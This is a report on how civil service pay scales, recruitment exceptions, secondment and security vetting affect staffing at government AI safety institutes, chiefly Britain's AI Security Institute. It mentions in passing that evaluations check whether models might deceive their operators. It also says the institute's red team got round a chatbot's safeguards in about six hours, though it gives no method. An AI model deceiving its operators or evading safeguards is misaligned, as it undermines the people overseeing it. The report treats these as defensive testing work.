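# Civil service hiring rules and pay scales in the staffing of government AI safety institutes

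## How a host body shapes hiring and pay

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and researches how to make them safer. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union set up institutes or offices over the next year or so. Each put its institute inside an existing body, such as a ministry or a standards agency, and the institute inherited that body's rules on whom it may hire, how fast, and at what pay. This existing body is called the host body. An institute's placement is the choice of host body and the legal form that choice gives the institute and its staff.

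The technical people these institutes need are scarce, and AI companies want them too. An institute may be short of them because of its host body, because its budget is small, or because so few people can do the work. Changing hosts would not by itself fix a small budget.

### What the institutes do, and who can do it

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. An evaluation might test whether a model could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a chemical weapon, whether its safeguards hold when people try to break them, or whether it might deceive its operators. UK AISI is not a regulator,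 does not declare models safe, and has no say over their release. The government argued that it should do the work itself because outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models, and because tests touching national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have access to.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One of its recent projects illustrates the labour involved in testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI worked on with the centre. The answers could be used for good or harm, and the aim was to measure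 "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Experts curated the questions, evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, and Scale then tested about 30 models. The best got roughly 67% right, and models mostly answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

Testing a model requires someone who knows enough chemistry to write a question whose answer matters, and someone else who knows enough about language models to tell whether a model lacks an ability or the testers prompted it badly. The British founding paper listed this second problem as a research topic in 2023. CAISI did not have to employ all of these people, because it worked with Scale under a joint research agreement. According to Scale, the company contributed skill in building tests and the government contributed knowledge of the risks.

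An institute competes with AI companies for the staff it does employ. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had openings on its job board in chemical and biological risk, cyber-security, alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes similar work. The duties include building tools to test "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and the team assesses models before release and coordinates with outside evaluators. A researcher who left a government institute for that job could end up working on the company's side of the same evaluations. Companies also compete for people without safety experience. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* calls for strong engineering and research skills but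 no earlier safety work.

### What the companies pay

In March 2026 Anthropic was advertising the alignment post, in San Francisco, at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. OpenAI was advertising a post in misalignment research at $295,000 to $445,000 in June 2026, and offered $380,000 to $500,000 for the agent safety post in September. All three posts also come with equity. At the senior end, Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* covers the company's search for a head of preparedness, the person in charge of testing new models for dangerous capabilities, at a base salary of $555,000 plus equity.

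These ranges can change quickly. In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported a range of $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher working on AI systems that improve themselves. By June, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 for what looks like the same post. If so, the bottom of the range rose by $85,000 in about a month.

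A fair benchmark for a safety researcher's base pay at a leading company in 2026 is roughly $300,000 to $500,000, or about £237,000 to £395,000 at the exchange rate IBTimes UK used. By contrast, the advertised salary for *Director AISI*, the head of the AI Security Institute, was £100,000 to £162,500 in June 2026. The benchmark rests on advertised ranges from two companies in one very expensive city, so it may overstate what the same firms would pay in London. It also leaves out equity, which could be worth a lot, or little if a company's valuation falls.

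A pay gap does not by itself show that an institute is short of staff. In the opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call technical staff UK AISI's "most critical asset" and credit the institute with drawing top talent into government despite its lower salaries. As evidence they link to an article by the civil service's recruitment regulator about an arrangement the regulator had helped design, which does not show how many candidates turned the institute down. Still, the institute offers early access to unreleased models, direct influence on policy and freedom from product pressure, according to its careers page, and some researchers will take a large pay cut for those.

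### Five things a host's rules can fix

A host body's rules can set pay, the number of posts, the speed and form of hiring competitions, who is eligible, and the length or type of contract.

A public employer normally assigns each post to a grade and each grade to a salary range, called a pay band. The pay ceiling is the highest salary the rules allow without special approval. A manager who wants to offer more can try to put the post in a higher grade, but higher grades often involve managing people and budgets, which is a poor fit for someone hired to run experiments. The alternative is to pay an allowance on top of the band, as Britain does for technical staff, or to use a different legal route with a higher limit, as American agencies sometimes can.

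Many governments also cap the number of posts separately from the budget, so a host can have funds for ten researchers but permission to hire only six. A host can also have approved posts but too little money to fill them. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the top of the companies' pay range, that would cover the salaries of twenty researchers and leave nothing for computing.

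A "staffing gap" can mean technical posts that are funded but unfilled, or skills an institute needs but has no post for. Job advertisements are a poor guide to either. Of the eight listings on UK AISI's job board in October 2026, at least four were "expressions of interest", which collect names and need not correspond to any vacancy.

Most civil services fill posts by open competition, which means they advertise, judge all applicants against the same criteria and appoint on merit. This is meant to keep ministers and managers from giving jobs to friends, but it takes time. The Civil Service Commission, the British regulator, says in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that specialists expect to start work one week after applying. The Commission gives no source for this, and a week seems fast even for a start-up. But UK AISI's process for technical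 candidates involves a written statement, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, which would be hard to fit into a week even without competition rules.

Eligibility depends on nationality and security clearance, and an institute can be open on the first but strict on the second. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute opens technical roles to almost all nationalities, with visa sponsorship, while applicants for non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Not every role needs clearance, but the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from Toronto to London can therefore start some work at once but may wait two years for the rest, which is likely to include the national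 security testing that the government had argued only it could do.

Security clearance can delay people an agency has already chosen. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported such a backlog at the US cybersecurity agency in September 2026. Offering these hires higher salaries would not have sped up their clearance.

The last constraint is the length of the contract. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), for example, lists UK AISI's head of testing as a temporary appointment of 24 months. Two years may suit a researcher who wants a spell in government before returning to a company or university, but it is a real drawback for someone giving up a permanent job and unvested shares. It also means that the institute keeps losing the people who know how its tests work.

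### Secondment

A secondment is a loan of staff from one employer to another. The person usually keeps a contract with the home employer, which may be a company, a university or another public body, and works under the borrower's direction for a fixed period before returning. The home employer usually keeps paying the salary, and the two employers agree whether the borrower refunds all, part or none of it.

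A staff loan can get round a pay ceiling because the ceiling applies to the host's own employees. A researcher who earns $400,000 at a company and spends a year on loan to an institute still earns $400,000, even if the host's top grade pays far less. If the host refunds the whole salary, taxpayers are paying the company rate under another budget heading, and a finance ministry may well limit the refund. If the company covers the salary, the institute pays nothing for the expert. The researcher may also fall outside the headcount cap, depending on how the government counts its staff. A loan does not remove the need for security clearance.

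Secondment can create a conflict of interest because the secondee's salary, promotion and perhaps shares still depend on the home employer. A researcher on loan from an AI company might have to test that company's models, or see a competitor's unreleased ones. The institute can keep the person away from such work, but this wastes more of their expertise the closer it is to the institute's main job. Loans from universities are less of a problem, but they probably bring in fewer people who have worked on the most advanced models.

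Outsiders may find it hard to judge how serious the conflict is in a given case. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) includes an industry secondee at the Treasury, approved for 18 months to work on reform of the Consumer Credit Act. The safeguards may be good, but the Commission's published tables list only the department, pay band, job title, length and name, not the secondee's home employer.

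### Whose rules they are

The host sets some of these rules itself and can change them. It usually decides how to run interviews, where to advertise and how to split its budget between salaries and other spending. Other rules come from higher authorities. A finance ministry may set pay scales, a personnel office or commission may enforce recruitment rules, and a legislature may write the terms of public employment into law. The host can use the discretion those rules leave, or ask for relief from them.

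In Britain, an institute can change some hiring practices itself, but others are set by law. UK AISI's interviews for non-technical posts follow civil service requirements, but the institute has dropped the rigid answer formats that many applicants dread, which required no change in the law. Departments are legally required to recruit through open competition unless one of the Civil Service Commission's ten categories of exception applies. According to the Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), a department needs the Commission's approval before using an exception for the most senior posts. A secondment counts as an exception even if it follows a fair and open competition. In 2024, UK AISI found that it could not recruit as it wished under these rules and had to make a case to the Commission, which gave it more flexibility, with conditions.

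This matters a good deal for any judgement about placement. If the rule that blocked a hire was the ministry's own, another ministry might have managed better. If it was a government-wide rule, every ministry would have run into it, and the institute would have needed either an exemption or a host outside the civil service altogether. The five hosts stand at different distances from central government:

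| Institute | Host body | Kind of host |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministry |
| CAISI (United States) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Agency of the Department of Commerce |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Public agency, legally separate from its ministry |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | State research institute |
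| European AI Office | European Commission | Executive body of the European Union |

The British case is the simplest, since the AI Security Institute is a directorate of its ministry. The American arrangement has become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials answer to two White House officials. In November, ABC News cited former government officials who said staff had been asked to report there informally, while the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. Later that month the centre was still publishing through its host, NIST, which sought comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI). An informal reporting line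 changes who gives the instructions but does not by itself change the employer, the pay bands or the hiring authority (the legal power under which a public body may appoint someone).

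## Britain's pay allowance for AI specialists

UK AISI is part of a ministry, so the researchers it employs directly are civil servants and receive a civil service base salary. For its best-paid researchers, that base is about £75,000. The institute advertises these posts at £145,000 and makes up the difference with a technical talent allowance.

### The salary scale

The AI Security Institute sorts technical posts into levels, each with one base salary and a range for the allowance. The table compares the scale in its 2025 *Research Scientist* advertisement with the newer one in its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 call for people to work on controlling AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement, which closed in July 2026, has the same figures as the newer scale.

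| Level | Total salary, both years | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2025 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £29,280–£39,280 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £42,505–£52,505 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £49,195–£59,195 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £56,230–£66,230 | £50,395–£60,395 |
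| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,230 | £70,395 |

The AI Security Institute explains on its careers page that "allowance" is a civil service term, and that staff receive the money in their normal pay and can spend it as they like. The 2026 advertisements use "take-home salary" for base salary plus allowance. That phrase usually means pay after tax, but the advertised figures are before tax.

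Within a level, only the allowance is negotiable. To offer a Level 5 candidate £115,000 instead of £105,000, the institute leaves the base at £61,620 and adds £10,000 to the allowance. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, which suggests they share a civil service grade. If so, a researcher can reach the top of the scale without a promotion into the grades that usually involve managing people and budgets.

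Base salaries rose by 8% to 12% between the two scales, but total pay did not change because the institute cut each allowance by the same amount. At Level 7, for example, it added £5,835 to the base and took £5,835 off the allowance. The institute gave no reason for the higher bases in its advertisements. Annual civil service pay awards are the most likely explanation, although 8% to 12% would be a lot for one year.

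So when base salary rises, a new technical recruit gets no extra pay, only a slightly better pension. The scales show what the institute offers newcomers, and existing staff may have done better or worse. But if the totals don't change, inflation will lower the real value of the ceiling every year, while AI companies can raise their offers within weeks.

### The pension

The employer's pension contribution is a generous 28.97%, but the institute calculates it on base salary alone. In 2025 a Level 7 researcher earned £145,000, of which £68,770 was base, so the employer contributed £19,923 a year. If the whole £145,000 had counted, the contribution would have been £42,007. The 2026 base of £74,605 raised the annual contribution by £1,690, to £21,613.

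The contribution is only a rough guide to what a researcher will receive. The main civil service scheme is a defined benefit scheme, so the pension depends on salary and length of service rather than on investment returns. A Level 7 researcher builds up a pension based on a salary of £74,605. This matters much more to a 50-year-old specialist who is thinking of staying until retirement than to a 28-year-old who plans to stay for two years.

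Some job sites print a much higher pension contribution. *Research Scientist, AISI*, an AI Security Institute advertisement on Jobs Go Public that uses the 2025 scale, lists a salary of £85,000 and a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full salary. The base salary at that level was £42,495, and the same rate applied to it gives £12,311.

The higher figure is probably a template error. On the same site, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advertises a human resources post at £44,620 and uses an almost identical sentence to give a pension contribution of £12,926. That sum is right because the post has no allowance, so the whole salary is base pay. Someone seems to have applied the same formula to the research post without subtracting the allowance. The careers page and both 2026 technical advertisements give the contribution as a share of base salary only.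 A candidate who relied on the job site would therefore have overvalued the offer by about £12,300 a year.

The allowance may also make it costly to move elsewhere in government. Civil servants from other departments can join the institute on loan, and the loan terms cover their grade on return. The advertisements do not mention any right to keep the allowance afterwards. A Level 7 researcher who went back to an ordinary post on the same base would presumably lose nearly half their pay. This gives people a reason to stay at the institute, but makes them less likely to take what they have learned to other departments.

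### Ordinary government digital pay

The British government pays most of its technologists under a separate scheme, the Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework. In its job advertisements, the institute says its technical posts fall outside this framework because the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI systems.

The institute applies this exemption broadly. It gives the same justification in its 2026 advertisement for a security engineer, but the job mostly involves securing cloud systems and software. Applicants had to be good engineers with an interest in security, and an understanding of AI risks was only one of several other things the institute might consider. The 2025 research scientist post could involve literature reviews, expert interviews and surveys. Eligibility seems to depend more on working at the institute than on having a particular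 skill. An engineer who secures cloud systems for another department might do similar work for lower pay, so the institute may be recruiting some people whom other departments would otherwise employ.

Those departments were already struggling to hire. In early 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines whether government spending is good value, reported on the government's use of AI. According to the security news site Information Security Buzz, the committee drew on a January 2025 government review, which found that half of digital and data recruitment campaigns failed. The review also found a 35% pay gap between the public and private sectors for technical architects, who design how an organisation's computer systems fit together. The committee asked the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which hosts UK AISI, to explain how their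 reforms would close the skills gap.

Even with the allowance, UK AISI's pay gap is no smaller than this. A Level 7 researcher at £145,000 earns 39% less than the bottom and 63% less than the top of the £237,000 to £395,000 benchmark for safety researchers at the leading companies. Without the allowance, the researcher would earn 69% less than the bottom. The gap with London employers may be smaller, but is unlikely to be much smaller than the gap for technical architects.

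Even so, the institute has managed to hire. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October that it had more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Half of the ordinary digital campaigns, which did not offer the allowance, failed, but the figures cannot show how much of the difference is due to pay. The institute also has a famous mission, early access to AI models and more freedom from the usual recruitment rules, and it has had to find far fewer people than the rest of government.

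### Pay above the ceiling

The £145,000 limit does not apply to everyone. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as the most that staff other than senior leaders can earn, and the institute's advertisements state only that "most offers" fall within the scale. The director's advertised range, £100,000 to £162,500, starts below what a Level 5 researcher earns and ends only £17,500 above Level 7, so a director could easily manage people who earn more.

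Senior staff seem to negotiate their pay individually. According to the job advertisement for the pay and reward lead, the lead coordinates "senior pay and reward cases", gathers evidence, opinions and risks for each one, and drafts a recommendation for senior leaders. The lead also works on the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", which the advertisement does not define.

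The AI Security Institute describes pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The person it hires to work on them will earn £20,380 less than the lowest-paid technical recruit. One measure of success for the post is "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues", which suggests that both had been lacking. The Institute would have little reason to make pay such a high priority if it found its pay scale adequate, though job advertisements tend to exaggerate the importance of the job, and an employer can work on retention before it has a serious problem.

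It is unclear who approved the allowance or when, although it was in use by 2025. The institute's advertisements and careers page include neither detail. The ministry probably did not decide alone. The pay and reward lead has to deal with senior officials across government, which suggests that the Treasury or the Cabinet Office has a say in unusual pay.

The institute's ministry may also have changed. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, wrote to the institute to ask for a meeting. He copied the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and at a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's careers page still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If the newer department has absorbed the older one, the institute's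 base salaries may eventually follow different pay bands. The institute could still keep researchers' total pay the same by adjusting the allowance, as it did in 2026.

### Senior departures

Several of the institute's leaders had left or changed roles by late 2026. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) hearing in October describes Irving as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. The two pages give no reasons for these departures.

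Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer, and as the prime minister's adviser on AI, at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to "personal circumstances". She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and became a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

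The director changed too. Adam Beaumont, a former senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May, and by early September Byrne was writing to Henry de Zoete as director. Interim directors are meant to be replaced, so this change is weak evidence about retention. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

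None of these changes has been publicly linked to pay. Leung's has a different stated cause, Beaumont's post was temporary, and the reasons for the other two are unknown. Irving left to help start something new, and founders do not always earn more than they did before. People rarely give money as their reason for leaving, so official explanations are weak evidence of whether pay played a part.

The pay ceiling does not apply to senior leaders, so these departures would be a poor test of it even if the reasons were known. A better test would be how many researchers at Levels 4 to 7 leave each year, and how many of them go to AI companies. Steadily losing researchers after two years, just as they had become good at the work, would be a more serious problem than losing one chief scientist.

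### Whether the ceiling keeps people away

The New York Times reports that recruiting is a challenge for the institute and mentions the £145,000 limit in the next sentence, but it does not give the number of vacancies or rejected offers. Leung was more positive, saying that the recruitment process let the institute "compete successfully" for people whom employers all over the world want. However, she was praising her own arrangement in publicity from the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that had helped to design the process, so this is not strong evidence either.

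At one point after Irving left, the institute's careers page listed no open technical roles. This might mean that the institute had filled its funded posts, but it could equally mean that it had run out of money or permission to hire. Its call for people to work on AI agents invites researchers whose ideas fit none of the current workstreams, which suggests that it wants skills for which it has no post.

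The ceiling's importance probably depends on where a candidate works now. The institute's staff come from universities, intelligence agencies and technology companies. For a university researcher in Britain, £85,000 may well be a raise. But the New York Times reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who leaves a $2 million salary for £145,000, or about $195,000, takes a 90% pay cut, and raising the ceiling to £200,000 would make little difference to that decision.

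The people most likely to respond to a higher ceiling are in between, such as a good engineer with a company offer of £237,000. A ceiling of £200,000 would cut that engineer's annual loss from £92,000 to £37,000. The newspaper interviewed people who accepted jobs at the institute, so its interviews are unlikely to show how many such people the institute loses.

Those who do accept a job at the institute get influence that is hard to find elsewhere, especially for young people. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard and leads its red team. The team recently got round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and OpenAI uses such findings to strengthen its systems. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United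 States given access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

This attraction has limits. According to The New York Times, the institute's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, unlike some staff at the companies. The institute also keeps much of its research private. It promises opportunities to publish in its job advertisements, but scientists who want to build an academic reputation might reasonably worry that there will be too few.

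Some staff call their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they accept the low pay because they expect it to be temporary. If this is common, the pay ceiling may limit how long people stay more than it stops them joining. That would fit both Leung's confidence about recruitment and the decision to create a post that deals with retention. It would also mean that the institute has to keep persuading new people to take a pay cut.

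Joining the institute can mean giving up investments as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by the middle of 2026 was heading for a valuation of about $900 billion, 225 times as much. Hogarth's stake would have grown by less than that, because companies issue new shares as they raise money, but he called the choice "expensive". A researcher with shares in a company whose models the institute tests could face a similar choice, and no realistic allowance would make up for the loss.

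Residency and visa rules can also be obstacles. Candidates for the security engineer post advertised in July 2026 should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, whereas the careers page gives two years as the usual minimum. The research scientist post on Jobs Go Public did not offer the institute's usual visa sponsorship. A researcher in California might therefore turn down either post for reasons other than the pay ceiling.

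### Parliament's view of the skills problem

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue that the UK must "retain, resource and constantly refresh capabilities at the frontier of AI development", and that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. They attribute the institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation from AI companies and access to talent, and want the government to protect and strengthen both.

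The committee also identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, none of which concerns pay or staffing. Most are missing legal powers and duties, such as a power to halt the release of a dangerous model. One proposed change, a legal right of access to companies' models, could still help with recruitment. Access is one of the main things the institute offers researchers in place of money, but companies currently grant it voluntarily and could withdraw it. A legal right would protect that access without adding to the pay budget.

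The committee's other proposals would probably increase the demand for specialists, who would be needed to verify companies' safety claims and interpret the incident reports that the committee wants to make compulsory. The government is also adding to the demand. Narayan announced in October that it would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A ceiling of £145,000 has been high enough to recruit about a hundred people, many of whom were willing to give up a great deal of money, but it may be too low to recruit several hundred.

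## Britain's exceptions from open recruitment

UK AISI has hired many of its technical staff through exceptions to the open competition that British law requires. The exceptions let it hire faster but normally limit an appointment to two years.

### The rule and the ways round it

Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires ministries to select new civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* require a panel of at least two people to run the competition, and its chair to approve the criteria, timetable and pay in advance. The panel ranks the candidates it finds suitable, and the ministry must offer the job to the top-ranked candidate. The ministry needs the Commission's approval to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary.

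These rules make it hard to hire a good candidate on the spot, because a better one may still apply. Ministries can recruit on a rolling basis, but they cannot hire anyone who did worse than a candidate they turned down. However, the principles set no minimum advertising period and do not require an interview, so some of the slowness of civil service hiring probably comes from habit rather than law.

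Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission make exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them, or if the civil service needs them to take part in a government employment initiative, such as a scheme for veterans. An exception can cover a single appointment or a whole category of appointments.

Three of the ten exceptions could cover a researcher at the institute. Exception 1 is for temporary appointments, when the need is too urgent or the job too short for a full competition. Exception 3 is for secondments from outside the civil service. Exception 4 is for people with highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks, when a competition is unlikely to find anyone suitable in time. Appointments under all three normally last up to two years.

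Ministries can usually apply these exceptions themselves, and the Commission audits them afterwards. But they need its approval in advance to appoint anyone at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (director level), or anyone in a lower grade who earns as much. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, put the salary threshold at £97,000 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, an article from about 2024.

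The institute's technical talent allowance raises many of its researchers' pay above that threshold. In 2025 the highest base salary on its technical scale was £68,770, well below the threshold, yet the Commission's records for that year include ordinary research and software engineers, so the allowance must count towards it. Everyone from Level 5 upwards earns at least £105,000, so without some special arrangement the ministry would have needed the Commission's consent to appoint each of them, as it would for a director.

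### The arrangement with the Commission

According to the Civil Service Commission, the institute's ministry argued in its 2024 business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed specialised AI and technical skills that it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission can reject such a case, or approve it with conditions such as a shorter term or extra reporting.

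It responded with class approvals, which it piloted at the institute. A ministry can get a class approval before it knows whom it will appoint, and can then make several appointments within agreed limits without asking about each person. The limits for the institute covered the type of role and the method of recruitment, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The ministry also had to report regularly on the people it had hired.

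The pilot began with a few appointments. After the institute strengthened its processes and improved its reporting, the Commission increased the number of exceptions the ministry could use, known as its "exception allowance" (which is separate from the pay allowance). The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it does not name.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments for April to September 2025, 15 of them at UK AISI. All 15 are 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1. The other 18 are secondments, such as lawyers on loan to the competition regulator and academics on loan to the Foreign Office. UK AISI was the only body on the list that used these approvals to employ people directly.

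The institute seems to have interpreted "skills not found across government" quite broadly. Four of the 15 jobs were in software engineering, and another was chief information security officer. Other departments employ people in both fields. These jobs may have required knowledge of advanced AI that ordinary government engineers lack, but the job titles alone don't show whether they did.

Oddly, the ministry also used the exception for temporary needs rather than the one for specialist skills. Owen explains the use of exceptions in AI by saying that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit in this field", which is a long-term problem that a series of two-year contracts does not solve. The choice may not matter much in practice, because both exceptions have the same time limit.

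The arrangement took shape while exceptions were under unusual scrutiny. After the July 2024 election, several appointments by exception attracted public interest, and the Commission reviewed the exceptions that ministries had made on their own authority in July and August. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's ministry, had made 16 in that period, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The department called this number typical and said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute.

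The review found fewer exceptions across government than usual for such a period, and the Commission was largely satisfied with how ministries had handled them. It still made six recommendations, including clearer justifications and several stages of approval. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page, about half of the organisations it regulates had fully implemented the recommendations a year later, and the rest had partly implemented them. The Commission also reviewed its own procedures and began to publish a monthly list of the senior exceptions it approves. The institute gained more freedom while the regulator was tightening its checks on everyone else, which suggests that the Commission found the institute's case persuasive.

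### How close the institute gets to a week

The Commission's benchmark for the field is one week from application to starting work. A class approval removes the wait for the regulator's consent but leaves the institute's own assessments in place.

The AI Safety Institute's advertisement for research scientists, which closed in August 2024, listed six possible assessment stages: a coding test, an initial interview, a take-home technical test, a formal interview to review that test, a third interview and a final interview. Candidates had 72 hours for the coding test. Successful candidates then needed a criminal record check and basic security screening.

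The institute saved time by considering applications as they came in, rather than waiting for the closing date. It marked the job "not fair and open" but still advertised it to the public and tested the applicants. The exception therefore seems to have freed the institute mainly from formally ranking candidates, and much less from the work of choosing between them.

Neither the institute nor the Commission gives an average time to hire. Hiring in six weeks instead of six months would be a big improvement, but still far from the benchmark.

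### When the two years end

The August 2024 advertisement offered a temporary appointment, a loan or a secondment, each for 12 to 24 months. None led to a permanent job at the institute. Existing civil servants could join only on loan, and needed their own department's agreement before they applied. Staff of certain other public bodies could join only on secondment. Applicants had to commit to at least a year and at least four days a week.

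Someone on loan or secondment normally has a job to go back to, but a researcher hired directly by the institute under an exception may not, and the law makes it difficult to keep them. Under section 10 of the Act, an appointment by exception does not count when a ministry later decides whether someone is already a civil servant. A researcher who has spent two years at the institute therefore still has to win an open competition to get a permanent post there or in another department.

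The exceptions offer few ways around this. Ministries can make temporary staff permanent without an open competition, but only in the two most junior grades. They can bring back former civil servants within five years of leaving, but only those who originally won an open competition. A researcher who joined the institute by exception, left for an AI company and wanted to return would not qualify. The institute could use a new exception, but would need the Commission's approval if less than 12 months had passed since the last one.

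The institute can also ask the Commission to extend an appointment beyond two years, but exceptions are meant to be rare, so repeated extensions for the same job would be hard to justify. It is simpler to advertise a permanent post and let the researcher compete for it. The researcher might lose, though, whereas a company could hire them without an open competition.

These limits are already starting to take effect. Anyone who joined through the August 2024 advertisement for the full 24 months would reach the end of their term in the second half of 2026 or soon after. The terms of the people on the Commission's 2025 list, who include the heads of testing and alignment, should start to run out in about spring 2027. How many of these staff the institute keeps, and by what route, would be a good measure of the exceptions' disadvantages.

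Short contracts let the institute change its mix of skills as AI changes, but they require a lot of recruitment. If the institute filled 100 technical posts on two-year terms and renewed none of them, it would have to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size.

### Nationality and vetting

In 2024 the institute applied the ordinary civil service nationality rules even to research scientists. The rules broadly admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and European citizens with settled or pre-settled status. But the institute encouraged ineligible people to apply, because it might be able to second them from their employer or from a third-party organisation.

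By 2026 the AI Security Institute had gone further and opened its technical roles to almost all nationalities. Policy and operations staff must still meet the ordinary rules, and the institute's careers page does not explain why. The most likely reason is that few people anywhere can do the technical work, while Britain has plenty of capable administrators and policy analysts. The institute may still rely partly on secondment to bring in foreign researchers legally, since it was already suggesting this in 2024. But it now says it can "hire" them, so it may have found a more direct method.

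The residence rules for vetting and the fixed terms each make some sense alone, but together they could keep a foreign specialist out of sensitive work for their whole time at the institute. Even the two lower vetting levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require two years in the UK, so a researcher who moves from abroad on a 24-month contract would qualify at about the time it ended.

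An extension or a first job elsewhere in Britain would help, but the problem affects the candidates the open nationality policy is meant to attract.

In 2024 the institute also tried to reach foreign specialists by going to them. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced an office in San Francisco to "tap global talent" and plans for secondments between the British and Canadian institutes.

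### Staff numbers and budget

In June 2023, when Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the government AI taskforce that preceded the institute, the ministry employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and by October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister. If the two counts cover similar kinds of staff, the team grew by two to three people a month in both periods.

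This is net growth, so the institute must have hired more people than that to replace those who left. The growth is weak evidence that the class approvals helped, because the institute was growing at about the same rate before it had them. The approvals may still have prevented growth from slowing as the institute got bigger.

Technical specialists are a minority of the staff. The AI Safety Institute's undated job advertisement, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, gives the institute's size as around 250 people. The non-technical staff presumably work in policy, operations and management, where the ordinary recruitment and nationality rules are less of an obstacle.

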